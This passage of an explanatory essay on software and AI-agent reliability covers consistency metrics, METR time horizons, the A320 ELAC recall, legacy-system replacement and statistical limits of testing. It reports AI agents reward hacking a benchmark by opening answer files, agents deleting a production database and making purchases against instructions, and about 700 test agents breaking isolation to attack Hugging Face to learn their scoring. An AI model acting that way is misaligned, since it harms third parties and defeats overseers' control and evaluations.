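Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model can solve a problem in more ways and so varies more from run to run. Agents generally chose similar kinds of action each time but took them in a different order. This variation matters much more to an auditor who has to approve a procedure than to someone who only wants working code. The researchers accept that variety can be useful and let users leave out this part of the score.

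Most models were close to perfect in robustness to faults, but the test was easier than its 20% fault rate suggests. In the paper's published procedure, the test software automatically retries a faulty call up to three times, with success probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail with probability 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 10.5%, so the agent has to handle a failure in only about 2% of calls. Rewording the instructions caused more trouble, especially on GAIA, where a slightly different reading of the question can lead to an entirely different search.

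The paper lists several other limits. It covers two benchmarks, with one set of supporting software for each, and uses another AI model, GPT-4o, to judge whether agents broke rules. The agents ran without deliberate randomness, which may have made them look more consistent than they would be in normal use. In an earlier version of the GAIA test, the answers were in a file the agents could open, and many agents went straight to websites that host the answers, a form of reward hacking. The final results come from a version that blocks both routes.

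### Would enough capability settle the matter?

Reliability is worth studying separately from accuracy because two models with equal accuracy can be very different to work with. If an agent always fails on the same kinds of task, for example, its owner can keep those tasks away from it. Raising accuracy to 100% would remove this difference, since a model that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues accept this but consider it irrelevant in practice, because current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks and researchers keep writing harder ones.

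The objection is stronger than this reply suggests when the job stays the same. If an agent's success rate on routine refunds rises from 80% to 99%, its consistency rises from 0.36 to 0.96 without any special effort. People who use better models for the same work will therefore get most of the benefit, but those who move on to harder work with each better model could stay at 80% indefinitely.

The reliability an agent needs also depends on who acts on its output. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks can be a useful assistant to a person who checks its work, but not an acceptable replacement for that person. Even the lowest safety integrity level requires a protection system to fail on fewer than one demand in ten. The most accurate agent on the tracker fails on one task in five, although its tasks are much harder than comparing a temperature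 with a limit.

### How errors add up over a long task

If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent, it gets n steps right in a row with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, an agent has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without an error and about a 13% chance of completing 200. To complete 69 steps 99% of the time, it would have to fail on no more than about one step in 6,900. This is the constant-failure-rate formula from reliability engineering, with steps in place of hours.

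The calculation is a good reason to distrust a high success rate on short tasks, but real agents don't follow it closely, partly because their steps are not independent. An agent that averages 99% per step could get every step right in 99 runs and every step wrong in the hundredth, because it misread the instructions. It would then succeed 99% of the time however long the task was. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports a milder version of this pattern in GPT-5. The model could complete about half of tasks that take a human expert around two hours, but its failures were concentrated in certain tasks. It always solved about a third of the tasks, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest.

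Agents can also recover from errors. A coding agent that runs its program and sees it crash can fix the mistake and continue. If the 99% agent catches and repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes, only one step in a thousand does lasting damage, and the chance of completing 69 steps rises from 50% to about 93%. Catching and repairing mistakes can therefore help as much as making a tenth as many. Noticing a mistake helps much less when it is hard to undo, such as a sent payment or a deleted file.

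Errors can also make further errors more likely, because an agent's earlier output becomes part of its later input. In 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing chatbot became argumentative in long conversations and told a journalist to leave his wife. Microsoft responded by limiting the length of conversations.

A 2026 study from Anthropic, *The Hot Mess of AI* by Hägele and colleagues, looked at what kind of errors models make as tasks get longer. It separates a model's errors into bias, the part that stays the same when the model repeats a task, and variance, the part that changes from one attempt to the next. "Incoherence" is the share of the error that comes from variance:

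incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

A model's incoherence is zero if it gives the same wrong answer a hundred times, and close to 1 if its answers scatter around the right one. Across the tasks and models in the study, errors became more incoherent the longer a model spent reasoning or acting. Larger models' errors were more coherent than smaller models' on easy tasks, but equally incoherent or more so on hard ones.

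Incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so a larger model can be more incoherent and still make fewer errors from both variance and bias. Hägele and colleagues confirmed that averaging several attempts reduces variance, but it leaves bias unchanged, just as four copies of a program with the same wrong setpoint all miss the same event. Repeating an attempt is also impossible when the action is irreversible. Hägele and colleagues take their results as a sign that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because a model could pursue a wrong goal consistently in the few situations where it matters most and still look erratic on average.

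### Task lengths at 50% and 80% success

METR's time horizons are the best-known measure of how long a task AI agents can complete. METR gives each task a length, usually the time skilled people took to complete it, and runs each model on each task six times. It then fits a curve that relates the model's probability of success to the logarithm of task length. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which the curve crosses those probabilities.

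In May 2026, METR estimated the 50% horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that only 5 of the 228 tasks took people that long, and METR warns that figures above 16 hours are unreliable. In February 2026, METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 14.5 hours for 50% success and 1 hour 3 minutes for 80%. A correction in March reduced the 50% estimate to about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

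These numbers include some of the clearest evidence that greater capability makes models more reliable. GPT-4, from March 2023, had an 80% horizon of 37 seconds, so the length of task that a leading model could complete four times out of five grew about a hundredfold in three years. But models did not always become more dependable on short tasks as they improved on long ones. In late 2025 Claude Opus 4.5 raised the 50% horizon to nearly five hours, while its 80% horizon, at 27 minutes, was slightly below that of an earlier OpenAI model.

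If agents failed at a constant rate per hour of work, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon, since ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 is 0.32. For Claude Opus 4.6, it was about a fourteenth. This wider gap fits GPT-5's results, in which the model solved some long tasks every time and failed some short ones every time. A task's length is only a rough guide to how hard an agent will find it.

Some of the gap comes from the method. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the March correction fixed a modelling mistake and lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Errors in the estimated task lengths also tend to lower 80% horizons and raise the best models' 50% horizons. One correction for these errors would reduce the 50% horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction. Even if Claude Opus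 4.6's 50% horizon fell by 60% from the corrected 12 hours, its 80% horizon would be less than a quarter of its 50% horizon, still below the third that a constant failure rate would give.

An engineer would want the horizon at 99% success or higher, which METR does not report. Measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Extending the original curve for Claude Opus 4.6 to 99% gives about nine seconds. That number is nearly meaningless as a prediction, but it shows how little we can infer about near-certain success from a 50% horizon of many hours.

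Two outside analyses support the trend more strongly than they support the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10%, but that the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

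### Are real tasks harder?

METR's original tasks are mostly self-contained software work with an automatic check at the end. In November 2026 it added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) used these to assess how well public models can do AI research. One task was to design a new AI evaluation, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

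The research group Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that top Epoch's index of benchmark results.

The largest claimed gap is in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), where the commentator Ramez Naam compares an extrapolation of METR's trend with data that OpenAI and Google released about their internal use of AI. The extrapolation gives the best models of September 2026 an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's own estimate and 177 times Google's, which implies estimates of about 12 and 9 minutes.

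Naam estimated the 26.7 hours from other benchmarks, and METR did not measure it. Comparing each company's model with the estimate for that same model reduces the ratios to 33 and 41. Some of the internal tasks may also have been impossible to complete as described. Naam discusses this objection, which is especially serious for an 80% horizon, because if a fifth of short requests were impossible, even a perfect agent could barely reach 80% on them. Still, a difference this large would be hard to explain by impossible tasks alone. Work inside a company depends on context that a test leaves out, and its quality often can't be checked automatically.

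### How far a failure can reach

A benchmark counts a misnamed folder and a deleted database as one failed task each. In 2025 the coding company Replit's agent deleted a customer's production database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's Operator bought something without asking the user to confirm. A New York City chatbot had earlier given businesses illegal advice. Rabanser and colleagues argue that their measures could have revealed each weakness before release. This is plausible, but they argue it in hindsight and did not test those systems.

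The paper's safety score uses the usual formula for risk, multiplying the probability of a violation by the average severity of violations, and subtracts the result from 1. A minor violation has a severity of 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a serious one 1. The paper keeps this score out of the overall reliability score so that good averages elsewhere cannot hide rare disasters. But the severity scale is capped, so the worst possible violation counts only four times as much as a minor one, whereas real losses can differ by a factor of a million.

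An incident in July 2026 was well beyond that ceiling. OpenAI was testing agents' cybersecurity skills when many of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform that companies and researchers use to share AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had been communicating, though OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from each other, and that about 700 joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored.

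Nobody can calculate an error rate from this one event without knowing how many similar tests ended uneventfully. The 700 failures were also not independent, because the agents faced the same situation and could influence each other. If each agent had separately had a 1% chance of joining, about 12 would have joined. This was a large-scale common-cause failure, so adding more agents of the same kind to watch them might not have helped.

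The incident is better evidence about how far the harm from a capable model can spread. The agents harmed an organisation that had no part in the test because they were skilled enough to break in and had a route to the outside. A weaker model looking for the scoring rules in the same way would probably have stopped at a login page, and its owner might have recorded only a failed task.

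## Is old software safer than a modern replacement?

A program's age does not determine its capability. A replacement may do the same job in a newer language or on newer hardware, and an old program can be more complex than its successor. The advantage of old software is that years of use have exposed some of its faults, which its owners have fixed or learned to work around. That advantage is smaller if nobody can still repair the system, or if attackers send it inputs that ordinary use never produced.

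### Do flaws thin out with age?

In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter (2006) studied OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers give unusual priority to security. They traced each reported vulnerability (a fault that an attacker can exploit) to the version that introduced it. Over seven and a half years and 15 versions, people reported vulnerabilities in the original code at a slowly falling rate. Those vulnerabilities had a median lifetime of at least 2.6 years.

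The original code didn't start out noticeably less vulnerable than the newer code. Ozment and Schechter found that it made up 61% of the lines in the latest version and accounted for 62% of reported vulnerabilities, almost exactly its share. This comparison favors the newer code, because people had had less time to find its flaws. The original code got safer because people kept finding and fixing its vulnerabilities.

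*Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, extended the study to 22 years of OpenBSD and added nine years of the Firefox browser. Both became more secure with time, but recent developers did not necessarily write more secure code than earlier ones. In a wider comparison described in XRDS's *Measuring the Occurrence of Security Bugs through Software Evolution*, security bugs neither rose nor fell significantly from version to version across projects, although individual projects had strong trends in both directions. These results are compatible because a new version of a program usually contains new code as well as old, so much of the code in a 20-year-old product can be from last year.

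In 2024 Google's security engineers put a number on the effect. They argued that vulnerabilities decay exponentially, so that the number per line in code of age t is

v(t) = v₀ e^(−t/τ)

where v₀ is the number per line in new code and τ is the average lifetime of a vulnerability. They estimated that five-year-old code has between 3.4 and 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code. The lower figure, based on published research, implies an average lifetime of about 4.1 years, and the higher one, based on Google's Android and Chromium projects, implies about 2.5. Half of the remaining vulnerabilities would then disappear every 2.8 or 1.7 years.

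The formula treats every flaw as equally easy to find. In practice people find the easy ones first, which is one of Lui Sha's postulates about software, so the last flaws probably survive longer than the formula predicts. The formula also assumes somebody is looking for flaws and repairing them. Software that nobody maintains doesn't improve with age, because even the flaws people find stay in it.

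Operators learn a system's quirks as well. Before the British air traffic outage of 2023, staff at NATS routinely handled the few flight plans that their software rejected by hand. This knowledge often isn't in any specification, so a replacement can make it useless without anyone deciding to discard it. But familiarity can also be dangerous, as in the case of the Therac-25 operator in Tyler, who was used to harmless stoppages.

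### TSB's weekend migration

The British bank TSB moved about five million customers to a new computer platform over a weekend in April 2018. It had rented its old platform from its former parent, Lloyds. An IT subsidiary of its new owner, the Spanish bank Sabadell, built the replacement. The customers' data arrived intact, but the platform began to fail as soon as people used it. Many customers could not log in or make payments, and TSB did not return to normal service until December.

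TSB's board commissioned an inquiry from the law firm Slaughter and May, which reported in 2019 that the platform had not been ready for all the bank's customers and that Sabadell's subsidiary had not been ready to run it. TSB had moved nearly all its customers in a single step, and tests of the platform under heavy use had covered only one of its two data centres. In 2022 British regulators fined the bank £48.65 million.

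TSB's migration is good evidence about how to migrate, but weak evidence that old platforms are safer. The inquiry's main criticisms would apply just as well to a bank that moved everyone to an older system without testing both data centres. If TSB had moved 1% of its customers first, about 50,000 people would have been exposed to the initial faults instead of five million. A trial that small could have missed a fault that appeared only under heavy load, so the bank would also have needed larger steps later.

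### The A320 recall

The largest recall in Airbus's history followed an update to one computer, a smaller change than TSB's replacement of a whole platform. An A320 has two elevator aileron computers (ELACs), which turn commands from the pilots or the autopilot into movements of the control surfaces that pitch and roll the aircraft. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose dropped without a command. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but 22 people had minor injuries, according to preliminary findings from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), as reproduced by NTSB Reports (2025).

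*Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the French investigators at BEA, reports that the dive lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. The dive probably happened as control switched between the two ELACs. JetBlue blamed the second ELAC and replaced it, according to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*.

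Four weeks later, Airbus concluded that the problem went beyond one broken unit. Its alert to airlines, *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025), described a vulnerability to solar flares in one model of the computer, ELAC B, when it ran software version L104. In the worst case, the elevators could move in a way that put more load on the aircraft than its structure could bear. The European regulator ordered airlines to return to the previous version, L103+, before the next passenger flight.

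The order affected about 6,000 aircraft, more than half of the roughly 11,300 in the A320 family. The National (2025) reported that about two-thirds of them needed only the earlier software reloaded, which Airbus estimated would take three hours of labour. Hundreds of others might need new hardware, because some older units cannot load software while installed in the aircraft. Within days, Airbus reported that fewer than 100 aircraft still needed work, according to Flying's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue*.

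### What did the newer version lack?

Neither regulators nor investigators have published an answer. The NTSB described the design of the ELAC software as a possible contributing factor, and its investigation was still open in May 2026. EASA's *Elevator Aileron Computer* (2026), the July directive that replaced the emergency order, keeps the ban on L104. It calls the computer's malfunction only a "possible contributing factor" and does not explain the mechanism.

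A high-energy particle can flip a single bit in a computer's memory or processor, turning a 0 into a 1 or the reverse. Dewi Daniels, an engineer who helped write the main international standard for aircraft software, explains in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (2026) that airliners tolerate this mainly through redundancy. If three channels do the same calculation, the two good ones outvote the corrupted one.

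Software can add another layer of protection. When Daniels worked on the Airbus A380's landing gear, its software kept three copies of every critical number, one with all its bits inverted. If a particle changed one copy, the program could detect the mismatch and restore the number from the other two. Daniels suspects that L104 introduced a new function that the other channels did not cross-check, and that the software did not protect the function's data well enough.

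This would explain why earlier software on the same hardware was unaffected. It also fits Airbus's statement that all software versions for ELAC E, a different model of the computer, were safe. But it is still a guess, and Daniels presents it as one. Daniels (2025) had suggested the same cause in *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, part of an earlier exchange among safety engineers. Another member of the list, Peter Ladkin, remarked in that exchange that people were astonished that the developers had got the system right and then got it wrong. Thales, which makes the computer, told Reuters that it was not responsible for the software in question.

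The flaw could have gone unnoticed for some time. Airbus' *A320 Family Digest of available enhancements* already listed L104 in February 2024, 20 months before the JetBlue incident. If only 500 aircraft had used it for one year at 3,000 hours each, they would have flown 1.5 million hours. A fault that appears once in a few million hours will go undetected in nearly any trial an airline could realistically run.

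### What the rollback gave up

L104 was a safety improvement. After certain failures, an A320's computers switch to a backup mode called alternate law, which has fewer automatic protections. In this mode, L104 limited how far the nose could rise with the flaps retracted, which delays a stall if a pilot pulls up too hard. It also kept some protections available after double failures that would previously have removed them. Going back to L103+ removed a possible cause of sudden dives, but also these defences against loss of control.

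Returning to old software can also mislead pilots. In an article about earlier ELAC versions, Airbus compared flying without an expected safety function to driving a car that you wrongly believe has anti-lock brakes. EASA's July directive therefore requires airlines to amend the flight manuals of the affected aircraft. It also lets them install later versions that Airbus has approved, so the old software need not be permanent.

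In 2016, nine years before the recall, a rule published by the US Department of Transportation required airlines to replace older ELAC versions with L97+, which was better at detecting blocked angle-of-attack sensors, including several blocked at once. Regulators therefore ordered both an upgrade and a downgrade of the same computer within a decade. Each order addressed a specific defect, and the software's age did not indicate which version was defective.

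### When keeping the old system stops being an option

Owners often have to replace old software because they can no longer maintain the hardware it runs on. In 2024 GAO reported that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) considered 51 of its 138 air traffic control systems unsustainable and another 54 potentially so. Manufacturers had stopped making some of the spare parts, and money for upgrades was short. Of these 105 systems, 58 had a critical effect on the safety or efficiency of air traffic, and some of the planned replacements were at least ten years from completion. An unsustainable system may work well today, but its owner may be unable to repair it after the next failure, and a record of past reliability does not reveal that risk.

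Expertise disappears, as parts do. When the people who wrote a program retire, knowledge of why it has its odder features is lost. Their successors become afraid to change it, and each repair they make is riskier because they understand the system less well. This partly offsets the advantage of age, since old code improves only if someone can fix it without adding new faults.

Congress provided $12.5 billion in 2025 for new air traffic control equipment, and in December 2025 the government chose the contractor Peraton to manage the work. The target date is the end of 2028. In 2026 the FAA has to keep the old equipment running while it installs the replacements, and both jobs need many of the same experts.

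A failure in January 2023 had prompted GAO's review. The FAA stopped all departures in the United States for about an hour and a half after losing the system that sends pilots safety notices. Contractors had accidentally deleted files while synchronising the main database with its backup. The FAA responded with some simple changes, including a one-hour delay before one of the backups copies the main database, which gives staff time to notice a mistake. A modern system without that delay could have failed in the same way, and the FAA added the delay without replacing the old system.

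Some old designs lack checks that their builders had no reason to include. American freight trains carry a device on the last car that can apply the brakes when it receives a radio command from the locomotive. In 2025 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, warned that this radio link, which dates from the 1980s, protects commands only with a checksum, a number calculated from a message to reveal accidental corruption. Anyone who knows the formula can calculate a valid checksum for a false message. Few people had the equipment to forge a signal when the railways adopted the device, but cheap programmable radios can now do it. The device had not deteriorated, but its operating conditions had changed, and its long record came mostly from a time when nobody was trying to stop trains by radio.

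### Memory-safe languages

The benefit of newer programming languages is among the best-measured reasons to prefer modern software. In C and C++, a mistake can let a program read or write memory outside the area it is supposed to use, and attackers often exploit such errors to take control. Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent most of them, either because the compiler rejects the program or because a check stops it when the mistake occurs at run time.

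Google reported in 2024 that memory errors had fallen from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24%, and in 2025 that the share had dropped below 20%. Its engineers achieved this by writing an increasing share of new code in memory-safe languages while leaving most of the old C and C++ in place, where the remaining flaws became fewer with age. This was efficient because the newest code has the most flaws. Google estimates that rewriting a five-year-old component would remove only between a third and a seventh as many vulnerabilities per line as writing a new component in a memory-safe language.

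In 2025 Google counted one potential memory vulnerability in about 5 million lines of Rust in Android, and engineers caught it before release. That is a rate of 0.2 per million lines, compared with a historical rate of about 1,000 per million for C and C++. A rate based on one case is uncertain, and the true figure for Rust could be about 1.1 per million, but that would still be around 900 times lower than the rate for C and C++.

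Some of this gap could come from how people counted vulnerabilities and how long they had looked for them. In OpenBSD, which is written mostly in C, Ozment and Schechter found at most 33 reported vulnerabilities per million lines of new code in any version. That is about a thirtieth of Google's figure for C and C++, even though it covers vulnerabilities of every kind. The Rust code is also younger than most of the code it was compared with, so some of its flaws may still be undiscovered. Both points are reasons not to apply Google's figures to another company's software, though neither comes close to explaining a 900-fold difference.

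Memory safety also covers only one class of fault. It would not have helped the British flight-plan software distinguish Deauville from Devil's Lake, and it gives no protection if a cosmic particle changes a number after the program has stored it correctly. When a Rust program tries to read past the end of a list, it normally stops. That works for a web server, which can restart, but a flight controller has to keep working, so engineers still have to decide what it should do after the language catches the error.

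### AI and flaws that survived for decades

The argument that older software is safer weakened in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Another had been in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, for 16 years, and automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without detecting it.

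The OpenBSD flaw was in the code for most of the period that Ozment and Schechter examined, but their count of reports could not include it. This doesn't refute their finding, because at the slower of Google's two decay rates, about one flaw in 700 would survive for 27 years, and a large operating system could easily have started with several hundred. But it does show that reports are a weak measure of safety. A falling number of reports can mean that few flaws remain, or that the remaining ones are too hard for current searchers to find.

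Anthropic withheld the model from general release because of its hacking ability. It gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software first. When Anthropic announced this, more than 99% of the vulnerabilities the model had found were still unpatched.

Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June 2026 and was more cautious about the size of the advance. It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but said the practical gain in finding them was unclear. Earlier models and human researchers could already find many such flaws. Better exploitation matters for old systems because it makes known but unrepaired flaws more dangerous, and unsupported software accumulates more of these each year.

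### Does long survival still count as evidence?

It depends on whether the old system has survived deliberate attacks or only ordinary use. Suppose a program fails on exactly one of the 2⁶⁴ possible values of a 64-bit input, and ordinary use supplies a million random values every second. After 27 years, the program will have processed about 8.5 × 10¹⁴ values, and the chance that it has met the failing value is about 1 in 22,000. This is an excellent record for protection against accidents, but it gives almost no assurance against an attacker who can read the code and work out the failing value, because the attacker needs only one attempt.

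Long survival was also once some evidence that software would resist attack, at least for popular software that many skilled people had studied. A flaw they had all missed was likely to take a lot of work to find. AI has reduced that work, so a given number of years without incident is now weaker evidence of future safety than it was in 2020.

A model's ability to read source code matters less for a system that attackers cannot reach. For example, it doesn't make a reactor trip built from relays easier to attack if the trip's only inputs are four temperature detectors. The owner still has to check that the system is isolated, since maintenance laptops and remote monitoring often connect equipment that its designers assumed would stand alone. If an old system has to exchange data with a network, engineers can leave it unchanged and put a small modern filter in front of it to reject malformed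 messages.

AI can also make maintained old software safer. When a model finds a flaw and the owner repairs it, attackers can no longer exploit that flaw, so the reduction in flaws that took OpenBSD years could take months. A system whose supplier has closed doesn't get these repairs, but it still faces attackers who use AI. Since 2026, whether someone can still repair a program has therefore mattered more than its age. Replacing the program doesn't automatically solve the problem, because new code has the most flaws on Google's curve, and AI models can search it just as easily.

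### How to replace a system safely

The old program is often the only complete record of what it does, so engineers start by recovering its requirements. They read the code, interview the operators, and record real inputs and outputs. They then have to decide which behaviours matter. For example, an old pump controller might always wait two seconds before restarting. The delay could protect the motor from overheating, or be left over from a slow relay that has since been removed. Leaving it out because nobody can explain it could burn out the motor, but copying every behaviour preserves features that no longer have a purpose, such as the alignment function that Ariane 5 inherited.

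The next step is usually to run both systems in parallel on the same live inputs. Only the old system acts, and a program records every case in which their outputs differ. A person has to judge each difference, because the old system may be wrong. Even when the outputs agree, both may be wrong because the systems follow the same mistaken requirement.

Parallel running works better for a bank or a flight-plan processor than for a feedback controller. In a control loop, a new controller running in parallel receives only data that result from the old controller's commands. It may respond sensibly in every situation the old controller creates and still, once in control, drive the process into a state that neither controller has encountered. Engineers therefore also need a simulation in which the new controller's commands take effect.

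Switching controllers can also cause trouble. While the old controller holds a valve at 40% open, a new PID controller monitoring the same process with slightly different settings may keep adding to its total of past errors, which it cannot correct, until its output reaches 70%. If engineers switched over then, the valve would jump. They prevent this by continually resetting the new controller's total so that its first command will also be 40%, a technique called bumpless transfer.

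AI has made the rewriting itself much faster. In February 2026 Andreas Kling, the founder of the Ladybird web browser, described using AI coding agents to translate part of its JavaScript engine, which runs the programs inside web pages, from C++ to Rust. Kling chose the order of the work and directed the agents with hundreds of small instructions. The agents produced about 25,000 lines in two weeks, which Kling estimated would have taken several months by hand.

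Kling required the new code to produce the same output as the old, byte for byte. In more than 65,000 tests, it failed none that the old version passed. Kling also browsed the web with both versions running side by side and compared their output on every script. The translated code kept some awkward patterns from the C++ original, which Kling accepted because changing the design at the same time would have made differences harder to interpret.

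This case was favourable because the old code still worked and could serve as a reference, the right answer was easy to compare, and few people depended on the browser. Requiring identical output also carries over any logical faults, so the replacement is only about as correct as the original. The method would not work for replacing one language model with another, since two good answers to the same request rarely match word for word. Someone would have to compare what the answers achieve, such as whether both agents refunded the right amount to the right customer.

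After the comparison, the new system takes over in stages, starting where a failure would do the least harm and taking on the full load only after the earlier stages have gone well. At each stage, it must be possible to return to the old system. Airbus's customers could return to L103+ because it was already certified, still available and, on most aircraft, quick to load, and because the aircraft kept no long-term records that only L104 could read. Going back is harder for a bank. Unless it has also been recording new payments on the old platform, returning to that platform would erase them and leave customers with incorrect balances.

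Keeping two systems up to date costs money and creates another connection that can fail, so the owner eventually has to turn the old one off. An owner who sets the conditions for that in advance, such as a full month-end at the bank with no unexplained differences, is less likely to do it just to meet a deadline. The old system may also stop being a safe fallback earlier than planned. If someone publishes a serious vulnerability in it that nobody can fix, going back may be more dangerous than staying with a faulty replacement.

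## How much reliability can testing show?

Before a new controller takes over, its owner needs to know how often it will fail. The most direct way to find out is to run it many times and count the failures. This works well for modest reliability targets, but it would take far too long for the targets aircraft must meet. The result also applies only to the version tested, under conditions like those of the test.

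### The rule of three

Suppose a reactor trip fails on each demand with probability p, and engineers test it on n independent demands. It passes every test with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. This is about 5% when p is 3/n, and lower when p is larger. So after n tests without a failure, engineers can claim with 95% confidence that p is below about 3/n.

Showing that a trip fails on fewer than one demand in a thousand takes 3,000 tests without a failure. If one test fails and the engineers don't change the program, they need about 4,700 tests in total. If they repair the fault, they should start counting again, because the repair may have added another fault.

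The 95% means that a trip less reliable than claimed would have had at least a 95% chance of failing at least once during the tests. The chance that this trip is reliable enough may not be 95%, because it also depends on how reliable it seemed before the tests.

The rule assumes that the tests resemble real demands and occur in realistic proportions. Running a deterministic program 3,000 times on the same temperature record counts as only one test. The rule also assumes that every failure is noticed. Fast computers have made very long simulated tests practical since the 1990s, but Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, point out that the main doubt is then whether the test equipment and the program that judges the answers are correct.

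### Aircraft and cars

For a limit of one failure per billion flight hours, the rule requires 3 billion hours of testing, or about 340,000 years. Testing 1,000 copies at once would still take 340 years.

Road deaths are more common per hour but still hard to test for. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock calculated that self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that they were at least that safe. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to do this. To have an 80% chance of detecting that the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, the same fleet would have to drive about 11 billion miles, which would take 500 years.

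The same fleet could show that it matches the human rate of reported crashes, 190 per 100 million miles, by driving for one month without a crash. Testing can therefore reveal much more about common failures than about the rare ones that kill people. A fleet of 2,000 cars could drive 275 million miles in under eight months, but a fleet that size is usually already in public service. Kalra and Paddock accepted that some uncertainty would remain when the cars went on sale, and recommended pilot studies and regulations that change as evidence comes in.

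### The limits of testing

Two papers from 1993 argued that testing alone cannot establish ultra-high reliability. One of them, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Engineers testing ten copies at once would wait about 114,000 years on average to see a failure.

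Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by asking what an observer should believe. If the observer starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000, but only about one chance in a million of lasting another billion. Even if a development method has succeeded in all eight projects that used it, a similar calculation gives the ninth only a 90% chance of success. Combining several kinds of evidence supports a stronger claim, but not one thousands of times stronger.

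These are limits on what people can know before a system enters service. Some software may be very reliable, and a long service record can eventually show that it is. American telephone switches, for example, reportedly met a target of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. Littlewood and Strigini later complained that readers thought they had proposed a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. They had claimed only that each kind of evidence can support claims of reliability up to some level, which depends on the system.

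Aviation regulators still approve software for critical jobs, based on how developers built and checked it. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes an avionics guidance document that does not rely on reliability models because they "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". Littlewood and Strigini thought regulators were in effect requiring a very low failure probability and then accepting evidence that could not show it. The two preferred systems that require less reliability from the software. British nuclear guidelines of the time, for example, did not let designers assume a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ per demand for safety-critical software, so designers who needed a lower figure had to add separate protection.

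### Can prior evidence shorten the test?

Kalra and Paddock's calculation uses only a car's mileage, but developers also have evidence from simulations, design reviews and tests of individual parts before they let a car onto the road. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) calculated how much such evidence could reduce the amount of road testing needed.

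In their example, a developer is already 90% confident that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers, which is odds of 9 to 1. The aim is to become 95% confident that it is at least as safe as they are, which is odds of 19 to 1. To be cautious, the calculation assumes that if the car has missed its goal, it is only just worse than a human driver, since a test has most trouble ruling that out. Driving n miles without a death then multiplies the odds by e^(n(p − ε)), where p is the human death rate per mile, 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, and ε is the goal, 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰. The number of miles required is

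n = ln(19/9) / (p − ε) ≈ 69 million

This is a quarter of 275 million miles. If the developer starts with only 10% confidence, or odds of 1 to 9, the figure rises to 476 million miles.

The saving in test miles is real, but most of the confidence existed before the test began. The developer already had to be 90% sure that the car would cause about one death in 9 billion miles, and the 69 million miles raised confidence in a much weaker claim to 95%. A simple safety subsystem that engineers can verify separately might justify that prior confidence, though a good record in simulation alone probably would not. The calculation also never supports a claim stronger than the original goal, however far the car drives. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 discussion among safety engineers, one of the paper's authors conceded that strong claims remain hard to prove.

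### Why simple programs are easier to test

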